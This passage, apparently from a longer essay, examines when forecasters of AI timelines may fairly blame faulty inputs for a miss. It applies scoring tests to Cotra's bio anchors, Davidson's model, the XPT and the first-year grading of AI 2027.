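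Algorithms would have to improve quickly, though. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Suppose GPT-5 used half as much training compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they improve 1.7-fold in six months, which does not make up for the missing half. They would have to improve fourfold a year for GPT-5 to match GPT-4.5, and faster for it to do better. A fourfold rate is within the range of published estimates. But Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that extra compute had contributed more to language models than better algorithms had between 2012 and 2023. For these two models, better algorithms would have to account for all of the gain and make up for the lost compute.

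This defense of a model is also too easy to make. Algorithmic progress is a residual, so a forecaster can attribute any gain to it. Anyone who uses this defense should have to say in advance what would change their mind.

She also has to decide whose compute the new algorithms save. Suppose an ordinary model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁵ to answer a question. A reasoning model reaches the same score with 10²⁵ FLOP of training but needs 10¹⁶ for each answer. The reasoning model uses less compute in total up to ten billion answers, and more after that. It is ten times more efficient for a researcher who wants to know when the capability will first exist, but less efficient for a company that wants to sell it to everyone. Since most definitions of transformative AI refer to effects on the economy, the compute needed to run a system probably belongs in the forecast.

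### Data that could settle it

The two readings make different predictions about models that labs could train now. A lab could take three ordinary models, trained with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and give them the same reinforcement learning. If each then scored as well as an ordinary model with ten times its compute, the technique would be a tenfold gain in efficiency, and a forecaster could account for it by multiplying compute by ten. If the gain were equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute for the smallest model but only a doubling for the largest, no single multiplier would be right, and a rate measured on today's models would be a poor guide to a threshold several orders of magnitude away.

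The gain from reasoning would also have to be similar across tasks. If reasoning helps as much as a hundredfold increase in compute in mathematics but not at all in translation, a single figure for effective compute doesn't mean much, and the forecaster needs a separate mapping from compute to capability for each kind of work. Epoch AI planned to publish specialised versions of its index during 2026, which could show such differences.

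Researchers could also compare the models at equal compute per answer, since an ordinary model can use extra compute too, for example by answering a question many times and submitting the best attempt. If a reasoning model keeps its lead, its developers have found a better method. If most of the lead disappears, most of the gain came from the compute used to answer questions, which the forecast left out because it counted only training compute.

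The most useful record would show how much compute each leading model since 2023 used for pre-training, reinforcement learning and answering questions. An analyst could then fit the old mapping from compute to scores on models from before o1, apply it to the total training compute of later models, and see how far off the predicted scores are. Reinforcement learning probably started as a small share of the total. If labs have been multiplying that share quickly, part of the recent progress came from spending and should slow once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as labs can afford. If scores rose much faster than total compute can explain, the algorithms improved. Labs have these figures for their own models but publish few of them. Outsiders can already roughly compare models at equal compute per answer, because developers charge by the token.

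## When a forecaster may fairly blame the inputs

The experts Tetlock studied could explain away almost any failed forecast. A forecaster who blames the inputs may be doing the same, or she may be right. Five tests help to tell the difference, and she can fail most of them before the forecast's target date by publishing too little.

### Five tests

To fairly blame an input, a forecaster should have published its value in advance. Cotra wrote down a rate of algorithmic progress in 2020, so critics know what she assumed. Forecaster C, who published only a headline forecast, fails this test.

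Ideally, the forecaster also chose the value before seeing what date it gave. When the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in the summer of 2026, its three forecasters said they had tried not to look at the results while setting their parameters. They admitted that they might have steered the results towards their existing views anyway, and that one of them, Eli Lifland, had looked at the output of a simple model before setting his parameters.

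A re-run meant to show that the inputs caused a miss has to change only the inputs. Crox's update of Davidson's model also lowered the threshold, so a defender can't attribute the whole change in the predicted date to the inputs.

A forecaster can fairly blame an input only if someone has measured it without using the outcome. Suppose that in 2030 she estimates that a capability needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and the capability arrives in 2033. She could infer that effective compute grew a hundredfold a year and claim that her threshold was right. She could defend any threshold by picking a growth rate to fit, so her forecast should be re-run with a rate that researchers measured on other tasks.

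The input forecast needs its own score. Otherwise a forecaster could be wrong about spending every time and still keep a perfect record by blaming the inputs.

Correct forecasts need the same examination as wrong ones. The programmer Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* scored the predictions of well-known futurists and found that the most accurate was right about 10 percent of the time, even with credit for events that happened for a different reason from the one predicted. Many futurists count only their successes, and someone who gets 4 percent of 500 predictions right can point to 20 hits. The futurist Patrick Dixon roughly foresaw how cheap telephone lines would become, but wrongly concluded that people would have many of them at home. A reader who checked only his price forecast would have trusted that conclusion too.

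### Conditions that never come about

Nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition is met. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 95 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 if some lab spends $500 billion on a single training run by 2028. If no lab does, she is neither right nor wrong. She could repeatedly avoid being scored this way. If she publishes ten such forecasts, each with an independent condition that has a 5 percent chance of being met, there is a 60 percent chance that nobody will ever score any of them. Nobody could test Moravec's 1974 forecast either, because it assumed a programme on the scale of Apollo that never happened, though he doesn't seem to have planned this.

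Asking the forecaster for the probability of the condition helps. If she says 60 percent to make her forecast look relevant, and no lab spends the money, her logarithmic score for the condition is −0.92. If she says 5 percent, she loses only 0.05, but her readers know they will probably never be able to check her conditional forecast of 95 percent. Asking for a second forecast, for the case where no lab spends the money, is better still because one of the two will always apply.

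Some of a forecast's conditions are easy to overlook. Karnofsky points out on his blog, Cold Takes, that Cotra's model treats computing power as the only major obstacle to transformative AI. But developers might find it extremely hard to get training data or practice environments for some crucial task, or a breakthrough in design might let them do without most of the trial and error. If a shortage of training environments delayed transformative AI until 2070, Cotra's defenders could correctly say that she had only forecast when somebody could afford the compute, but anyone who had relied on her date as an arrival date would still have been misled.

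### Scoring only the surprises

People usually look into forecasts after something dramatic has happened, and this distorts the scores. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that each of 100 capabilities will arrive within a year. The first says 10 percent every time, the second says 90 percent, and ten of the capabilities arrive. On those ten, the first forecaster's average logarithmic score is −2.30 and the second's is −0.11. Over all 100, the first averages −0.33 and the second −2.08, so judging them only on the ten that arrived would favor the worse forecaster.

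Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that this can happen even to the best possible forecast. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part, and another always gave the overall average. A third, whom they called the extremist, added 2.5 to the first forecaster's number.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
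|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always gives the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster does by far the worst overall but the best on the most extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues found that this effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, which AI progress isn't. They also found that evaluators can safely sort cases by forecast instead of outcome, for example by taking every event a forecaster gave a 10 percent chance and counting how many happened.

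The XPT's four AI surprises are a selection of this kind. The AI experts gave them higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, but experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 settled questions. The AI experts may well have known more about AI, but four cases of fast progress are weak evidence of that, since a group that overestimated progress in every technology would have done just as well on those four.

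Selection also affects the search for faulty inputs. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday. A manager who checks the sales forecast only on such days will find it too low, even if it is right on average. Similarly, if a hundred forecasters guess the rate of algorithmic progress, some too high and some too low, those whose dates come out too late will mostly be those who guessed too low. The low estimates of algorithmic progress in Cotra's and Davidson's models therefore don't show that forecasters in general underestimate it. Testing that would require re-running forecasts that came out too early as well.

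### Does a warning earn credit?

Cotra worked on her report mainly between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted it that September, with a warning that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues did not publish their threefold rate until 2024. By then, at least two critics had questioned her assumption about algorithmic progress.

Nostalgebraist's criticism was in circulation by September 2022, when Luu's essay linked to it. He focused mainly on the falling price of computation. He found that if computers never got any cheaper, Cotra's model still gave a 34 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. In a passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, he added that this 34 percent depended on her forecast of algorithmic progress, which she had based on one paper about image classifiers. He wrote that readers who distrusted that forecast should be even more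 sceptical of all her numbers. He didn't say whether her rate of algorithmic progress was too fast or too slow.

Late in the same year, Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, said that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was too slow, partly because language models seemed to be improving faster than image models. His best guess was that the compute needed halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years, compared with Cotra's 2 to 3.5. That is a 1.5- to 1.7-fold gain each year, which on a log scale closes between a fifth and a third of the gap between her rate and the later measurement. His median for when the compute would be available was 2036, sixteen years before hers. But he had also cut the compute needed to run a transformative model by one and a half orders of magnitude and changed the weights on her anchors, so faster algorithmic progress accounts for only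 part of the difference.

Hobbhahn was wrong about other things. He expected chips to get cheaper more slowly than Cotra did, and later said this was probably a mistake. In a later note he also put substantial probability on AI that could automate most current jobs before 2026, and no such AI arrived. One correct forecast about algorithms is not enough reason to trust him on everything.

These criticisms make it harder to argue that nobody could have known. But Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra, as Alexander notes, and his best guess was still much too low.

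Cotra's own warning is harder to judge. She clearly didn't invent the weakness afterwards, and she told critics where to look, but she knew the number was weak and still used single values for it. A verbal warning doesn't make a forecast less precise, whereas a wider range does. For example, one forecaster might put 90 percent on slow algorithmic progress and 10 percent on fast, and mention that she has hardly looked into it, while another puts 60 percent on slow and 40 percent on fast.

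If progress is fast, the first scores −2.30 and the second −0.92. If it is slow, the first scores −0.11 and the second −0.51. The second forecaster scores worse when her doubts turn out to be unnecessary, so she has less reason to express them just to protect herself from blame. Cotra's warning was like the first forecaster's. It deserves credit for candour and made the model easier to check, but it doesn't improve the input's score.

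### AI 2027 after its first year

AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, April 2025) is a scenario in which AI takes over coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He adds that they chose to be specific even though a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true.

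In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first year of their own scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The quantities they could measure had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Quantity | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Seven separate predictions | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
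| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Central path of the 2025 timelines model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9-fold by the end of 2026 | At the end of 2025, about the level they had assumed for the start of the scenario |

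Compute was roughly on time and revenue was slightly early, but the coding benchmark rose only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. If compute had also been late, Kokotajlo and Lifland could have blamed it for the shortfall. Since it mostly wasn't, the shortfall seems to come largely from how much capability compute produces, which they say is the source of most of their uncertainty about timelines.

The forecasters may still have a partial excuse. They are very unsure, but their best guess is that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. If they are right and the scenario's capabilities depended on larger training runs, those runs were late. The faulty tests that OpenAI's audit found in SWE-bench Verified may also explain some of the benchmark miss.

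The forecasters have a better excuse for their error on the speed-up of research. AI Futures Project explains that its figure for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced developers took longer when they could use AI coding tools. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the AI 2027 side says this quantity scored only 17 percent mostly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of the starting level, not of the rate. They can fairly blame that input, although they still got it wrong, because they had published the starting figure and another organisation corrected it with an experiment that had nothing to do with their forecast dates.

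The 65 percent also depends on the averaging method. It is based on averages for categories of prediction, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent because seven of them are about compute. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight averaged about 53 percent. Leaving out the compute predictions gives a better measure of how well the scenario predicted capability.

An error in the graph that the forecasters originally published also complicates the good result for coding tasks. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph. The first figure is fairer to the model, but the second matters to anyone who relied on the graph.

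In the summer of 2026 the forecasters graded the scenario again and put progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo used 75 percent for his own forecast. AI progress may have caught up a little, but the forecasters had also removed some outdated predictions from the comparison, including benchmark scores for mid-2025 and compute for late 2025. Removing them was reasonable, but it means the two grades don't measure the same thing.

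### Applying the tests

| Test | Cotra | Davidson | XPT forecasters | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did they state the inputs beforehand? | Yes | Yes | Yes, three of them | Yes, with dates |
| Can a re-run change only the inputs? | Yes: 2033 instead of 2051 in a simplified version | Yes: late 2034 instead of 2040 | No, because they gave no mapping | Only with the 2025 timelines model, since the story itself is a single path |
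| Can others measure the inputs independently? | Spending and chip prices yes, algorithms partly | Physical compute yes, algorithms partly | Yes, but mostly by outside estimates | Compute roughly, research speed-up poorly |
| How good were the inputs? | Good on spending, poor on algorithms | Too slow on physical compute and algorithms | Far too low on spending | Compute mostly on pace |
| What do the hits look like up close? | Spending for 2025 came close, but a high starting level offset slow growth | No date to check yet | About as good as extending trends | Revenue came early although some capabilities came late |

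Cotra has the strongest case for blaming an input, because she published everything a critic needs. But she can blame it only for the part of the error that disappears in a clean re-run with the input corrected. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects even this defence, arguing that estimating the compute AGI requires is the hard part of such a model and that her estimate was seriously wrong.

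Cotra's threshold is also hard to refute. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that her compute requirements cover more than 20 orders of magnitude. A range that wide is rarely far wrong in any one year, so the fact that it hasn't been refuted is weak evidence for it.

AI 2027 had revenue and capability rising together, so its correct revenue forecast needs examining. If revenue arrived on time without all of the predicted capability, the forecast was right partly for the wrong reasons.

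### What forecasters should publish now

The AI Futures Project now forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments slowing it down. Until the summer of 2026, the project's documentation implied that its dates already allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The new wording removes that confusion, but someone will still have to decide whether the condition held. A lab that pauses training for a month after a security incident might be slowing down, or might be developing AI as fast as it safely can. For the forecasts to be scored later, the project would have to list the events that would void them, name someone to judge whether they occurred, state how likely it thinks the condition is, and give a second set of dates for a world with slowdowns.

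It would also have to choose a way to measure uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers at leading companies. In a simple version of the project's latest model, uplift minus one grows exponentially until uplift is high enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2-fold, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires 20-fold uplift. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives spring 2028.

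The date depends heavily on who measures the starting point. Kokotajlo takes an uplift of 1.04-fold, from a METR study, as roughly the lower limit. With the same doubling time, that figure gives a wait of about 44 months, until spring 2030. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of about 4-fold in April 2026, which gives a date in autumn 2027. If the forecasters name the survey or trial now, readers can check after a year whether it shows the 6-fold uplift that Kokotajlo's numbers imply. Otherwise the forecasters will be able to choose between studies once the results are in.

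Projections that assume a compute slowdown should state the yearly compute they assume. Whitfill and colleagues, who used OpenAI's projection, already do much of this. They should also keep a dated copy of their online model, because readers can't tell from an updated version what the original would have predicted.

The AI Futures Project made a similar projection when it graded AI 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the forecasters expect growth in training compute and in human research staff to slow. They adjusted a newer model so that it gave the right dates without a slowdown, then added the slowdown and got mid-2028 to mid-2030. The two projections differ only in assumed growth, so anyone who later knows the actual growth can tell which one applies. To cover growth in between,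 the forecasters would need to publish the assumed rates next to the dates.

AI 2027 also predicts that by the end of 2026, less than three months away, the leading company will have $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Its prediction for the length of coding task that AI completes 80 percent of the time is harder to score. The scenario's pace implies about three working weeks under the 2025 model and about a year under the newer one. A measurement of three weeks in December would be on schedule by the first model and far behind by the second, so the forecasters should say beforehand which one counts. They also expect such long tasks to become harder to measure, so they should name a substitute in case nobody can measure them.

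Forecasters should also say what they think a benchmark score means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI can expect it to arrive late without expecting slow benchmark progress. It gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. If two forecasters agree on benchmarks but disagree on when human-level AI will arrive, and they publish only their benchmark predictions, they will get the same marks and their dates will remain untested. The one with the later date should list the tasks they expect high-scoring systems to fail, so that others can test those systems when they come out.
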